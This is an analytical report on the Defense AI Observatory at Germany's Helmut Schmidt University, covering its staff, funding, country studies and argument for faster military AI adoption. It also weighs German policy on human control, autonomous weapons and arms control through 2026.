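# The Defense AI Observatory in European debates on military AI: its stance and its reception

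## What the Observatory is and what it publishes

The Defense AI Observatory (DAIO) is a small research group at Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg, one of the two universities of the German armed forces, the Bundeswehr. Its researchers follow how armed forces around the world use artificial intelligence. Its main product is a numbered series of studies, most of which cover one country each. The series had reached no. 35 by July 2026.

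The group calls its subject defence AI, meaning any use of artificial intelligence by armed forces, from predicting when a truck will need a spare part to guiding a missile. Many armed forces follow a 2018 US Department of Defense strategy in understanding AI as machines doing tasks that normally require human intelligence. Because the term is so broad, someone can want more defence AI in repair depots while opposing any use of it to choose targets.

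Europeans disagree about how far and how fast their armed forces should adopt AI. Some want a treaty against weapons that pick their own targets, while others accept military AI under strict rules. The Observatory's own staff mostly write out of concern that forces such as the Bundeswehr are adopting the technology too slowly. Russia's war against Ukraine has intensified the debate. *AI in Defence in Europe* (2026), a typical overview by the law firm CMS, notes that AI already helps to read satellite images and drone footage, detect cyber threats and organise supplies, and that governments have to decide how to use it without losing human control or legal accountability.

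### Directors and researchers

The Observatory belongs to the university's Chair of Political Theory, held by Gary Schaal. Schaal directs the group with Heiko Borchert; *Erfolg braucht Taktik*, a paper on simulated combat by Borchert, Brandlhuber and Schaal, lists both as co-directors. Schaal is an academic who also holds two posts close to defence policy: co-director of the German Institute for Defence and Strategic Studies (GIDS) and spokesman of the university's Democratic Resilience Center. The author note in *Die Einschläge kommen näher* (Masuhr and Schaal, 2026), a paper on German attitudes to military AI, lists both posts. Borchert also runs a consulting firm on strategic affairs, according to *Heiko Borchert*, a profile on the website of the Estonian defence think tank ICDS.

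The Observatory's work has three streams, according to its study of Germany, *Master and Servant* (Borchert, Schütz and Verbovszky, 2023). They cover how military organisations change in culture, concepts and structure; present and future wars, and what armed forces learn in them about new technology; and the defence industry. In 2023 Torben Schütz, then a doctoral candidate at the university, oversaw the work on conflict. Joseph Verbovszky, who had worked in international coordination and strategic analysis at defence companies, covered industry. He wrote his doctoral thesis at the other Bundeswehr university, in Munich, on "structural pacifism", a name for the German habit of putting conformity with the country's post-war identity before effectiveness in security policy.

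By spring 2025 the university also listed two other researchers at the Observatory, Niklas Masuhr and Karl Hufnagl. Masuhr, who is working on a doctorate at Helmut Schmidt University according to the university's website, previously analysed the war in Ukraine at ETH Zurich. Hufnagl's university page lists military planning, unmanned systems and proxy forces among Hufnagl's research interests. None of the listed researchers is a computer scientist, according to their published biographies. They are political scientists and strategists, so their studies focus more on institutions than on algorithms.

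### The university and the money

The Wissenschaftsrat's *Stellungnahme zum Zentrum für Digitalisierungs- und Technologieforschung der Bundeswehr (dtec.bw)* (2023), an evaluation by the council that advises German governments on science policy, gives the fullest account of the Bundeswehr universities' dual legal status. The federal government founded the two universities to give future officers an academic education, and changes in state law now let the universities teach civilians as well. They are free in research and teaching, can award doctorates and govern their own academic affairs, in line with the constitutional guarantee of academic freedom. In all other matters they are agencies of the Ministry of Defence and have no separate legal personality. Researchers at the Observatory therefore work within the ministry's organisation but do not take its orders on what to conclude.

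The Observatory's funding is linked to the same ministry less directly, through dtec.bw, the Bundeswehr universities' centre for digital and technology research. The Wissenschaftsrat described dtec.bw as a bracket around a set of research projects, with no institution behind it, and noted that it falls under academic self-government and outside the ministry's own defence research. The ministry and the two universities set it up in August 2020 as part of Germany's Covid-19 stimulus package, with €500 million in the federal budget for the years to 2024. In summer 2021 the German government included it in the national plan for NextGenerationEU, the European Union's pandemic recovery fund. That fund was to supply another €100 million in each of 2025 and 2026, on condition of a good external evaluation and measurable milestones.

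dtec.bw funds the Observatory through GhostPlay, a project that develops AI battlefield tactics in simulation and that dtec.bw commissioned in 2021, according to the defence publisher Janes. The Observatory is formally part of GhostPlay, so the university catalogues even the series' study of New Zealand, *Small force, big data* (Steff, 2026), under a project whose official title describes a simulation environment for tactical decisions at the highest operational tempo.

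The funding originates with the EU, but the EU's name on the studies does not mean that it endorses their content. The universities selected the dtec.bw projects on academic grounds, and the Ministry of Defence released them. Although the centre carries a military label, the government told the Bundestag, the German parliament, in 2020 that dtec.bw itself would not finance armaments projects.

On the public record, it is doubtful that any of this will continue after 2026. The Bundestag's *Forschungs- und Innovationsförderung der Bundesregierung bei Agenturen, Behörden, Hubs und Laboren* (2026) contains the government's answers of 20 January 2026 to questions from the Green parliamentary group. The government said that all dtec.bw projects run until the European recovery money ends at the close of 2026. It praised the centre's work as highly topical and important, in almost the same words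 the Wissenschaftsrat had used in 2023, but named no follow-on funding in the public part of its answers. It sent the centre's budget figures to parliament separately, in a restricted document.

The Wissenschaftsrat had anticipated the problem. It supported an extension through 2025 and 2026 with declining funding, and thought €100 million a year was more than the two universities could use well. For 2027 onward, it advised the ministry to set its goals before choosing a form of funding, which could be a more focused dtec.bw or a competition open to universities and research institutes across Germany. In an open competition, a group like the Observatory would have to compete with civilian groups for funding. The council also noted that the stimulus money could not create permanent posts, so the research fellows' jobs are presumably less secure than Schaal's professorship.

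### The country studies

The Observatory began commissioning country studies in 2022. In 2024 it published updated, shortened versions of 25 of them in an open-access book, *The Very Long Game*. The book covers the United States, China, Estonia, Iran, Singapore and Taiwan, among others, as well as Russia, Ukraine and Israel, which were all at war at the time. Fourteen of the 25 studies cover members of NATO or the EU.

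Every author answers the same six questions, which the editors adapted from a standard military checklist for planning new capabilities. The German study is a convenient example of the answers.

| Question | What the author covers | Answer for Germany in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| How does the country think about defence AI? | Military concepts and policies that shape its use | The national AI strategy of 2018 and its 2020 update leave defence out; a ministry paper of 2019 fills the gap |
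| How does it develop it? | Research priorities, projects, companies and institutes | Most projects support command and reconnaissance, which are politically easier than weapons |
| How does it organise it? | New bodies and procedures | The ministry and the services are adapting at different speeds |
| How does it fund it? | Spending and its priorities | About €50 million a year for AI-related software |
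| What does it field and operate? | Systems already in use | Crisis early warning, radar warning receivers for helicopters, image processing for missiles, warehouse management |
| How does it train for it? | Education of soldiers and officers | The staff college plans to add AI to its curriculum from 2024; the Hamburg university is preparing AI degrees |

The common plan lets readers compare, for example, the training of Danish and Indian officers without first reconciling two quite different books, but it works less well for spending. In the introduction to *The Very Long Game*, Borchert concedes that funding is the hardest item to compare, because states have no agreed way of counting what they spend on defence AI and some publish nothing. The German figure of €50 million shows the difficulty. The government's special fund for the Bundeswehr had earmarked more than €400 million for research,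 technology and AI, but that sum also covered digital infrastructure. Borchert and colleagues reached the €50 million estimate by analysing the non-public budgets of current projects. They also interviewed more than a dozen senior Bundeswehr and industry experts, all anonymous. Few outsiders have such access, so few can check the estimate.

The six questions are also not neutral, because they measure adoption. They follow a technology from idea to military use, so a country with little to report under "field and operate" will tend to look behind. Law and ethics have no heading of their own, and in the German study they get a subsection under the first question. Authors can still criticize adoption within this plan, and some do.

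The series continued after the book. *A careful walk on thin ice* (Ario Bimo and Jatmiko, 2025), study no. 31, covered Indonesia in November 2025. In March 2026, *Controlled adaptation and integration* (Fiott, 2026), no. 33, covered Belgium, and *Fragmented efforts* (Moralez and Rivas, 2026), no. 34, covered Brazil. Steff's study of New Zealand came out in July. The series also includes thematic studies, so the numbering does not match the number of countries covered. For example, *How AI Learns the Bundeswehr's "Innere Führung"* (Hofstetter and Verbovszky, 2023), no. 10, applies an engineering standard for ethical values to the Bundeswehr's leadership code, which treats soldiers as citizens in uniform bound by law and conscience.

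Most of the country authors do not work for the Observatory. Lauren Kahn wrote on the United States, Kenneth Payne on Britain and Robert Engen on Canada, while the Observatory's own people wrote the German chapter. Daniel Fiott's institute in Brussels, the CSDS, lists the Belgian study among its own researchers' publications. It would therefore be wrong to quote any country study as the Observatory's opinion. The authors also differ in how optimistic they are. Kahn (2023) names the American problem in her title, *Risky Incrementalism*. Engen thinks Canada could become a cautionary tale, and blames the structure and culture of its forces more than its technology. Alastair Finlan calls Sweden's prospects potentially very bright. Andreas Graae, writing on Denmark, questions whether a government can aim to be a front-runner in AI while confining its ambitions for military AI to security politics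 and ethics.

The Observatory still shapes all the country studies. It chooses the countries and the authors and sets the six questions, and the university library lists Schaal as editor or contributor on the recent issues. But the German study, the introduction to the book, and the papers from GhostPlay are better evidence of the group's own position, because its directors and fellows signed them.

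### Terms of the debate

An *autonomous weapon system* is a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Ships' guns that fire at incoming missiles on their own are an example, and they are decades older than the current wave of AI. The term does not cover drones that a pilot steers by remote control, however advanced they are.

*Human in the loop* means that a person must approve each decision before the machine acts. If the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, the human is "on" the loop. Masuhr and Schaal observe that international discussion has moved away from strictly requiring a human in the loop towards "meaningful human control", and that governments word even this differently. The United States speaks of appropriate levels of human judgement, whereas Germany and France ask for both judgement and control.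 When Borchert and colleagues write that humans must always remain in the loop, they are reporting a belief that dominates German politics, not making a demand of their own.

*Responsible military AI* means accepting military AI as long as it is subject to rules on lawfulness, testing, human judgement and accountability. The German Ministry of Defence takes this approach. In September 2025 it provisionally put into force the main parts of a draft concept for AI. The government told the Bundestag that the concept is meant to build ethical principles and legal requirements into AI systems at every stage, from development to use.

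*Arms control* means agreements between states that limit or forbid certain weapons or ways of using them. In the debate on military AI, it usually refers to a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, although states can also make political declarations that are not legally binding. Arms control differs from responsible military AI mainly in who can change the rules. A ministry can rewrite its own concept at any time, but a state that has ratified a treaty has a legal obligation to the other parties to comply with it.

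## The argument for faster adoption

The Observatory makes its fullest case for changing German policy in *Master and Servant*, its 2023 study of Germany. Borchert and colleagues argue that German politicians judge military technology first by whether the public accepts it and only then by how effective it is. As a result, they say, the Bundeswehr uses AI mostly for decision support and reconnaissance, and adds it piecemeal to large procurement projects. This leaves the forces less capable than a war in Europe would require. In the title, AI is the servant because it is a tool under human command, and the status quo is the master because officers can introduce new ideas only through old procedures.

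Each step is open to objection. Except where a published critic is named, the objections below come from comparing the study with its own evidence and with later documents.

### Acceptance before effect

The claim about acceptance rests on Verbovszky's concept of structural pacifism, which has one part about identity and one about procedure. West Germany defined itself against its authoritarian past, and its politicians learned to argue from past catastrophes that must not be repeated: "never again war", "never again alone", "never again Auschwitz". These lessons can conflict, since a government that stands by its allies or stops a genocide may have to fight. When they do, a policy counts as right if it reconciles them.

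Procedure makes this harder, because the Chancellery, five ministries, the coalition parties and small groups in parliament all have interests at stake, and even a small group can sometimes block a decision. Officials therefore make proposals acceptable to everyone before any committee discusses them, a practice Verbovszky calls "reverse consensus". Borchert and colleagues consider the resulting policy good at conforming but only sometimes effective. They see similar habits in German policy on nanotechnology and space, which focuses on risks and early regulation and gives little attention to military uses. One interviewee told them defence AI was for "humanitarian precision", a phrase they interpret as a way for the Bundeswehr to win legitimacy from politicians.

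Yet public acceptance may be a democratic requirement rather than a defect. Citizens control their armed forces partly through parliamentary budgets and coalition bargaining. Borchert and colleagues argue that planning lags behind operations partly because the constitution requires defence money to come out of the annual budget. If democratic control causes delay, they would have to show that the harm from delay outweighs the benefit of control. They cite the historian Frank Biess's view that German fear of catastrophe helped stabilise the country's democracy, but they do not weigh that benefit against the military loss.

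Lieutenant General Michael Vetter, chief information officer of the defence ministry (BMVg), takes a position close to this objection. In the ministry's AI concept, *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026, K-9000/102), he calls the free democratic order the supreme premise for weighing the technology's risks. He also asks for speed in the same statement, so he evidently does not think Germany has to choose between the two.

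Defenders of the study can reasonably reply that reverse consensus can remove an option before parliament sees it. Officials drop the option because they guess it would be unpopular, though parliament might have approved it. On this reading, the practice weakens democratic control, and the complaint is more about timidity than about democracy. But Borchert and colleagues describe no AI project that was dropped this way. The one project they describe as losing its place in the Bundeswehr special fund, the submarine missile IDAS, lost it after the Federal Audit Office criticised the fund's spending priorities.

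### Decision support first, weapons later

Much of the work that Borchert and colleagues found in 2023 concerns "common operational pictures", shared displays of what is happening at sea, in the air or in space. One project, MITA, fuses data from a network of sensors to show enemy troop movements in three dimensions. Because such displays attract little political attention, the Bundeswehr can use them to find out what AI does well and badly. Borchert and colleagues list only one project solely under weapons effects, Wild Hornets, which develops tactics for swarms of air-launched weapons. GhostPlay's team takes part in it.

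They also explain that the Bundeswehr acquires AI piecemeal because its planners have to describe the capability they need without naming a technology, so they tend not to ask for technologies they do not know. AI then comes as one component of an aircraft or tank programme, which makes it hard to tell what it costs or adds.

The evidence for a bias against weapons is weaker than it looks, because the authors chose the projects to show the range of current work, and such a list cannot establish what most projects do. Several projects that fall into more than one category do concern weapons. Eastern Flank, a successor to MITA, is meant to pass target data to weapons automatically, and the planned European combat aircraft is meant to use AI to find and aim at targets. The IRIS-T missile, already in service, uses image processing to tell aircraft from decoy flares.

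It is also unclear whether pacifism is the cause. The German Navy lagged behind the other services in 2023, which the authors attribute to savings plans so severe that the Navy had removed advanced technology from its ships. They would answer that political neglect caused the shortage of money, but other countries' forces are in a similar position. Borchert reports in his introduction to *The Very Long Game* that most of the 25 countries it covers use AI to improve what they already do, and that all of them still work within an approach built on data and human control. Few of them share Germany's post-war identity. Structural pacifism may explain why Germany is more cautious than some of its allies, but it cannot be the main reason for a pattern that the United States, France and Britain also show.

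### What a war would demand

Borchert and colleagues judge the Bundeswehr against its own forecasts and argue that it falls short. Its planners expect fast, complex battles in which forces must shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it. In 2022 the chief of defence called for processing sensor data close to the sensor, because an enemy will jam the links to headquarters. Borchert and colleagues fear that the Bundeswehr's preference for shared situation pictures encourages centralised command, which breaks down easily when battles move fast and links are jammed. They also found that some systems were not connected to each other. Preview, the ministry's crisis early warning software, tracks more than 60 indicators from public sources, but in 2023 it had no link to classified data or to the operational pictures.

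These weaknesses are real, but they do not show how much the Bundeswehr loses militarily by having little AI. The paper itself criticizes the lack of any precise statement of what AI should contribute, and if there is none, nobody can estimate the loss. It also reports that the forces are mainly busy closing basic gaps left by three decades of neglect, and AI has to compete with those needs for money and staff.

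The war in Ukraine does not show clearly whether faster adoption brings an advantage. Borchert observed in 2024 that Russia and Ukraine used AI for almost the same purposes, which made it hard to see how either would gain an edge from it. Even so, a force without AI could lose to one that has it, which may be a reason to adopt it. The chief of defence made a similar argument in 2022. Borchert has also proposed a useful test, which is whether an air-defence system with AI engages more targets, with less ammunition and in less time. The 2023 study contains no such comparison.

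### What an outsider can check

The study's footnotes cite many public documents, including strategies, budget laws, company announcements and service publications. Anyone can confirm, for example, that the 2023 budget provided about €330 million for defence research and technology, almost €200 million less than the year before.

The account of what happens inside the ministry rests largely on the anonymous interviews. The footnotes give the date of each interview but not the interviewee's rank, office or company, so readers cannot tell whether a claim comes from the military or from industry. Some findings rest on a single conversation. The group was also one-sided, as the authors thank experts from the Bundeswehr and industry but no politicians. Their evidence on politicians' motives therefore comes partly from people whom those politicians direct or pay.

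The estimate of €50 million a year for AI software has five components. It sounds firmer in the study's summary than in the funding chapter, where it is described as rough and parts of it as speculation.

| Component | Yearly amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Three AI projects at the Hamburg university, including GhostPlay | €5–7.5 million | Combined four-year budget of €20–30 million |
| MissionLab at the Munich university | About €5 million | Total budget of about €20 million |
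| AI for the planned European combat aircraft | Low tens of millions | Authors' speculation |
| AI for surveillance on the eastern flank | Low single-digit millions | Authors' speculation, within a budget line of €16 million |
| Projects the authors did not know about | Not stated | A calculated reserve |

Only the two universities' projects have stated budgets, and they account for €10–12.5 million, at most a quarter of the total. One of the Hamburg projects develops fault diagnosis for the International Space Station, which is defence AI only in a loose sense. The total is good enough to show that Germany was spending little in 2023, but it would be a poor baseline for measuring growth since then.

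### The four recommendations

Borchert and colleagues first ask the Bundeswehr to specify which capabilities AI will improve, by when, and how mature the technology has to be. They also suggest drawing up a roadmap covering command, reconnaissance, weapons effects and support, and turning the army's test units into a permanent laboratory for all the services.

They also want an industrial policy for defence AI. The government had named AI a national key technology, but the ministry wrote in 2019 that the Bundeswehr was not the driver of AI innovation and would mostly adapt civilian products. They consider this a mistake, because few civilian companies build systems that work with little data and under jamming. Many civilian researchers also refuse to work for the military. More than 70 German universities and colleges had adopted a "civil clause" against defence research, and the German AI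 Association, with about 400 member companies, followed a similar rule.

Germany should decide what it wants to offer its allies. It could share computing centres, provide AI opponents for training, or build a test laboratory that combines simulation with value-based engineering, a method of turning ethical values into technical requirements.

The last recommendation concerns certification. The manufacturer of a tank or aircraft bears ultimate responsibility for it, even when another company's software alters how it behaves, and can resist changes. The paper finds no easy solution but suggests testing new software on a simulated copy of the system.

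The advice on testing, allies and certification all leads to more simulation, which is what GhostPlay builds. The authors therefore recommend a method in which their own project has an interest. That does not make the advice wrong, since testing software in a simulator is cheaper and safer than testing it in combat.

### The three waves of AI

The roadmap would sort projects by the three waves of AI described by DARPA, the US defence research agency. First-wave AI applies rules written by experts, as tax software does. Second-wave AI learns statistical patterns from data. For example, it can learn to recognise tanks from thousands of labelled photographs. Third-wave AI is a research goal. Its machines would understand and reason in context, and work with people more as colleagues than as tools.

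In the introduction to the book, Borchert explains why this matters to the Observatory. Technology companies can train second-wave systems on the data customers give them in return for services. Armed forces have much less data, and what they have describes past operations. In war they may also lose the bandwidth to share it.

The third-wave methods Borchert describes include reinforcement learning, in which a program generates its own data by trying out actions in an environment and learns from the results. A Markov decision process is one way to describe such a problem mathematically. The system starts in a state *s*, chooses an action *a*, moves to a new state *s′* with probability *P(s′ | s, a)*, and receives a reward. The aim is to find a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, that earns the highest expected total reward. This fits combat in one respect, because an early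 decision limits what a commander can do later. But the basic model doesn't fit a commander whose sensors are jammed, because it assumes that the decision-maker knows the current state. Models that allow for hidden information are much harder to solve.

Another reason for caution is that a program trained in simulation also learns the simulation's mistakes, and someone has to decide what earns a reward. Borchert expects third-wave systems to hold back or de-escalate when appropriate, but he is describing their intended behavior rather than anything demonstrated by a system in service. Of the 25 countries, only the United States had officially explored the military benefits of third-wave systems by 2024.

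The scheme is also becoming outdated, because it predates today's large language models. These models learn from enormous amounts of data, as second-wave systems do, yet can work through long tasks in context. A planner who asked only which wave a product belongs to could easily misjudge it.

### Faster at what?

The German study supports the common description of the Observatory's message as a call for faster adoption, but Borchert's introduction to *The Very Long Game* fits it less well. He opens with a Ukrainian fighter's dismissal of AI as nonsense and partly agrees, because technology changes little unless culture, concepts and organisation change with it. Estonia is a leader in digital government, but its conservative military has been slow to adopt AI. In the United States, many experiments never become regular procurement programmes.

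Borchert is most critical of the belief that data is the key asset. All 25 countries describe data as their most important strategic resource and are building strategies and buying hardware to exploit it. He thinks this approach is likely to slow the military use of AI. A ministry could therefore spend more and act sooner while moving further from what he recommends.

He also calls it misleading to ask which nation is leading, since countries differ in their ambitions, threats and industries. For the same reason, it is hard to say that Germany is behind without first specifying the standard. The recommendation to define what AI is for therefore matters more than any demand for speed. Even so, Borchert wants armed forces to move from central data platforms to decentralised systems that learn for themselves, which would be a bigger change than speeding up what they already do.

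### German policy in 2026

The BMVg has moved much closer to the Observatory's position on how fast to adopt AI. In K-9000/102, which took effect on 9 April 2026, it tells its staff to enable the responsible use of AI and not to restrict or delay it substantially. They must consider the risks of doing without AI, such as inferiority to an enemy, as well as the risks of using it, and should prohibit a use only as a last resort. They must also check whether the military exemption from the EU's AI Act applies, partly because the act's paperwork could delay new capabilities.

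The ministry's wording has also changed. In the 2019 paper that Borchert and colleagues quote, the ministry wrote that AI could, in extreme cases, transform the chain from sensor to weapon. In 2026 it uses much the same sentence to say that AI will change how the forces fight. This suggests that the ministry does not put acceptance before effect, although it still wants to correct the public habit of equating military AI with lethal autonomous weapons.

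The ministry has made less progress on saying what AI is for. The public version of the concept mentions uses such as mixed teams of soldiers and machines, but gives no dates or levels of maturity for particular capabilities. It leaves the services and agencies to explore possible uses, and describes this work as only beginning. The classified version may contain more. Contrary to Borchert's advice, the ministry still treats good data as a strategic resource. But it does require the forces to develop and practise fallback procedures in case the AI or the network fails.

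In 2023 Borchert and colleagues found "local kingdoms" within the Bundeswehr, where services pursued their own projects and shared too little. The ministry's response is a chief AI officer for the whole ministry, another for the Bundeswehr, and a council that brings those responsible together. The council can set principles and draw up strategies and rules, but existing responsibilities do not change, and new roles have to fit within existing resources. These changes may improve information sharing, but a service that prefers its own project can probably keep it.

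Changes in procurement could matter more. The ministry wants shared, reusable AI services on a common digital platform, with joint funding for systems that several parts of the forces use. This would separate at least some AI from the big weapons programmes. It also wants frequent software updates, even during missions. Every system needs a conformity check and an approval before use, and a retrained model must be validated again. Testing therefore limits how fast updates can be made, which is why the ministry wants to automate much of it. These rules begin to give Germany the certification system that the 2023 study called for, but they do not by themselves settle who is responsible for an aircraft after another company has changed its software.

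On industrial policy, the government still lists AI as a key technology, and the ministry writes that it now has to put this into practice. *KI-Souveränität der Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (Universitäten der Bundeswehr Hamburg und München, 2026), a study the two universities prepared in February at the ministry's request, proposes doing so through common rules for testing and validating safety-critical models, secure training facilities cut off from the internet, less dependence on single suppliers, a German robotics industry and, in the long run, the ability to train large language models from scratch. It also recommends European software for rule-based AI, the first of the three waves, because people can follow how such systems reach a decision.

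Three of the study's eleven named authors are officers at the ministry, so its agreement with the ministry's concept is not independent support. The Universitäten der Bundeswehr Hamburg und München nonetheless acknowledge that binding standards could reduce the performance of systems and that Germany's own language models could quickly go out of date. Buying a finished foreign model will usually be quicker than building one at home. The ministry asks its buyers to consider both quick availability and digital sovereignty, but does not say which should take priority when they conflict.

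## Human control, autonomous weapons and arms control

In the two pages that *Master and Servant* devotes to ethics, Borchert and colleagues mainly worry that the German debate is too narrow. Senior officers insist that AI must stay subordinate to people, but they are nearly always talking about lethal autonomous weapons, which the study calls a "somewhat precarious focus". One example is General Ansgar Rieks, then deputy chief of the air force, who said that nobody wanted autonomous weapons "we can no longer control".

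They have a point, since most of the projects they list collect or sort information, and a debate about killer robots offers little guidance on a program that ranks threats on a map. But the two subjects are harder to separate than they suggest. If an officer approves whatever the program ranks first, the program has largely determined the target, even though the weapon is not autonomous.

They also found the ministry's guidance on applying ethical principles vague. By 2023 others had begun to fill the gap. GhostPlay was exploring an engineering standard for ethical values, the electrical engineers' association VDE had proposed a label for trustworthy AI, and an independent panel was advising on the planned European combat aircraft.

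None of the Observatory's main texts argues for or against a treaty, whether these two pages, the study of Innere Führung or Borchert's introduction to *The Very Long Game*. Borchert and colleagues report without further comment that Germany rejects lethal autonomous weapons. Borchert expresses two doubts in his introduction, but neither rules out supporting a treaty. He is sceptical about why states ask for rules, and thinks Russia and China want global regulation mainly to restrain the United States, which may have similar motives. He also expects third-wave AI to be hard to contain, because it needs less data and better mathematics can reduce the computing power it uses.

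### Ten officers on AI in combat

Hofstetter and Verbovszky discuss the subject in much more depth. Their study of Innere Führung used interviews from 2022 with ten Bundeswehr officers, a sample they say is not representative. Hofstetter is also responsible for ethical values in GhostPlay, in which her company is a partner.

The officers were asked to explain the tension between Innere Führung and AI, so that a "morally good Smart Comrade" could emerge which the Bundeswehr would willingly use. The guiding question also included technological leadership as a goal. An officer who thought that nobody should build such a machine would have had to reject the question. All ten supported the use of AI, but given the question and the sample, this is weak evidence of opinion in the forces. Their reasons and conditions for supporting it are more informative.

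The study concerns "tactical AI", software that decides how to fight. One officer says that the Bundeswehr will win if it works at machine speed, and that this means taking the human out. The officer adds that people always react to this with horror. Hofstetter and Verbovszky largely share the officer's expectation. They foresee AI that directs units during battle and cuts the time for planning air operations to a third or a quarter. They write that in future "the AI is the commander" rather than a tool the commander uses.

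They give no date for this forecast and little evidence. It also fits badly with *Master and Servant*, which the Observatory published the same year and which describes AI as a tool under human command. Verbovszky co-wrote both. The German study mostly describes how the Bundeswehr thinks, so the two do not strictly contradict each other, but the group presents no single view of its own on human control.

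### Responsibility and time

Despite the forecast, Hofstetter and Verbovszky deny that a machine can ever bear responsibility. They argue that only a person can act freely and that AI has no will or motives of its own. The officers agree that responsibility lies with the military leader who uses the system. One compares the system to a guided missile, saying that the soldier who fires it can no longer steer it but still has to answer for it if it hits a civilian jet. The same officer says that nobody will be able to pass the blame to a developer who wrote the program five years earlier.

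They make this conditional on realistic training and on standards that specify how often a system must reach the right result in a given scenario. One of them wants leaders to decide for themselves whether to use AI at all. That officer also raises the problem that, even if the machine's decision led to fewer deaths, the families of the dead would have nobody to talk to about it.

The study attributes people's feeling that the machine decides to timing. A tactical AI may act long after a commander has activated it, or too fast for anyone to follow, but in both cases the human decision came earlier. The study compares this with backgammon, where a program makes a move now and learns only much later whether it helped. On this view, the commander's unease is largely psychological, because people dislike waiting for the consequences of a decision, and the remedy is willpower.

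This explanation leaves out a practical reason for unease. The situation can change after the commander has activated the weapon. If a bus drove into the area, human troops might notice it and hold their fire. One officer likens using AI to sending troops to take a position ten kilometres away, and a colonel thinks AI is well suited to the German tradition of mission command, in which a superior sets the goal and leaves the method to subordinates. But the comparison fails where Innere Führung matters most. Innere Führung requires soldiers to refuse criminal orders and lets them follow their conscience, and by the study's own account a machine has no conscience.

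### From dignity to a countdown

Hofstetter and Verbovszky propose to build the values into the system through value-based engineering. The method follows IEEE 7000, a standard that the engineers' institute IEEE published in 2021. A "value lead", trained in ethics and familiar with the field, guides the work and is supposed to keep personal opinions out of it. The standard applies to one system at a time, so a company cannot obtain a general certificate of good conduct. Members of the standards body agreed only narrowly that the standard could apply to weapons.

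The study's example is the Smart Gepard, an imagined conversion of a retired three-person anti-aircraft tank into an uncrewed robot.

| Step | Task | Result for the Smart Gepard |
|---|---|---|
| Context of use | Define the system, its surroundings and the people it affects | A demonstration model concerns auditors and parliament; combat in Ukraine concerns soldiers, civilians and enemy governments |
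| Values | Ask those affected what is good or harmful about the system | Human dignity, which one participant wants to protect by having a person authorise fire |
| Priorities | Group and rank the values in the light of the law and the maker's aims | Those affected approve the tables that link their statements to values, and then rank them |
| Requirements | Turn each value into something that engineers can test | The screen shows how likely the target is to be legitimate and how long firing would be useful; the operator presses a button to hand over the engagement |
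| Risk controls | Ask what could make a requirement fail | Developers test the countdown on unfamiliar data, or publish the test data |

In the second step, the participants consider the system's consequences (utilitarianism), the rules that should hold for everyone (duty ethics), and the system's effect on its users' character (virtue ethics). Virtue ethics raises the question of whether killing from a distance will make operators careless.

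The method is useful because an inspector can check what it produces. An inspector can test whether a countdown shows eight seconds when only three remain, but cannot test a requirement as general as "respect human dignity". The method also records who asked for what, which would help an inquiry after an accident.

The example also shows how much of its original meaning a requirement can lose by the time it is built into a system. The participant wanted a person to decide, but the operator gets a percentage, a clock and a button. A system could meet the requirement whether the clock allows a minute, which gives the operator time to look at the target, or three seconds, when the operator can do little except trust the percentage.

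The study's example figure of 98.9 per cent also needs careful interpretation. Even if it is accurate, on average about 1.1 of every 100 such targets will be wrong, and if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong target in 100 is 1 − 0.989¹⁰⁰, or about 67 per cent. Hofstetter and Verbovszky recognise that this is not an ordinary technical risk and ask for a separate assessment and early precautions. They do not specify the percentage below which the machine must not fire.

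The study counts civilians and opposing governments among those affected by a Smart Gepard in combat, but the only values it reports from interviews are those of Bundeswehr officers. It says that the manufacturer's justified economic interests must count when the values are ranked. It describes no step at which participants could conclude that the weapon should not be built.

### Demands for limits

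Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of non-governmental organisations, wants that conclusion written into law for some weapons. It campaigns for a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and regulate the others. The campaign argues that a machine that selects a person by matching sensor data to a profile treats that person as an object, even when it picks a lawful target.

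The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a special role in promoting the laws of war, has recommended a similar division since 2021. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that apply force against persons. For other autonomous weapons, it proposes limits on the kind of target and on the area, duration and scale of use, with human supervisors able to step in and switch the weapon off. An uncrewed Gepard could be legal under these rules if it fired only at drones, but not if it fired at infantry.

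The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) take a more permissive approach. The Netherlands and South Korea co-hosted the first in The Hague in 2023, and South Korea hosted the next in 2024. Governments that endorse the summit documents accept military AI and promise to use it lawfully, with people accountable and appropriately involved. These political promises are not legally binding. Borchert notes that India advocates responsible use but did not sign the 2023 call to action.

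Germany takes part in REAIM and supports international rules on lethal autonomous weapons, but the BMVg defines these weapons very narrowly. Under K-9000/102, its AI rules of April 2026, such a weapon must be intended primarily to use lethal force against persons alone. It must also perceive its surroundings, assess the situation, decide, act rationally, evaluate the result and learn from it, all without any human influence or control. The definition excludes a weapon that finds and attacks people on its own but learns nothing from the results, and one designed to destroy tanks with their crews inside. Germany can therefore reject lethal autonomous weapons and still buy many weapons that select and attack targets by themselves.

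For those, the ministry relies on human control, which it distinguishes from human interaction. People should take part in selecting and attacking targets whenever possible, but not every shot requires it. Less involvement may be enough in air combat or at sea, far from civilians, than in a city. Germany and France consider control sufficient if, among other things, people

- understand how the weapon works and how its surroundings affect it,
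- can assess and monitor its reliability,
- set its mission, types of target, duration and area of operation,
- carry out the legal review that the Geneva Conventions' first additional protocol requires for new weapons, and
- answer for the decision to use it, and for any violation of the laws of war.

The ministry's conditions are much more specific than the guidance that Borchert and colleagues called vague in 2023, and their limits on target, time and area resemble the ICRC's. However, the ICRC would forbid any autonomous weapon to attack people, while the ministry would allow such attacks if these conditions are met.

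### The UN talks in November 2026

Germany and France want all parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to commit to conditions of this kind. The parties met in Geneva from 16 November 2026. Russia held up the proceedings at the start of the week in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

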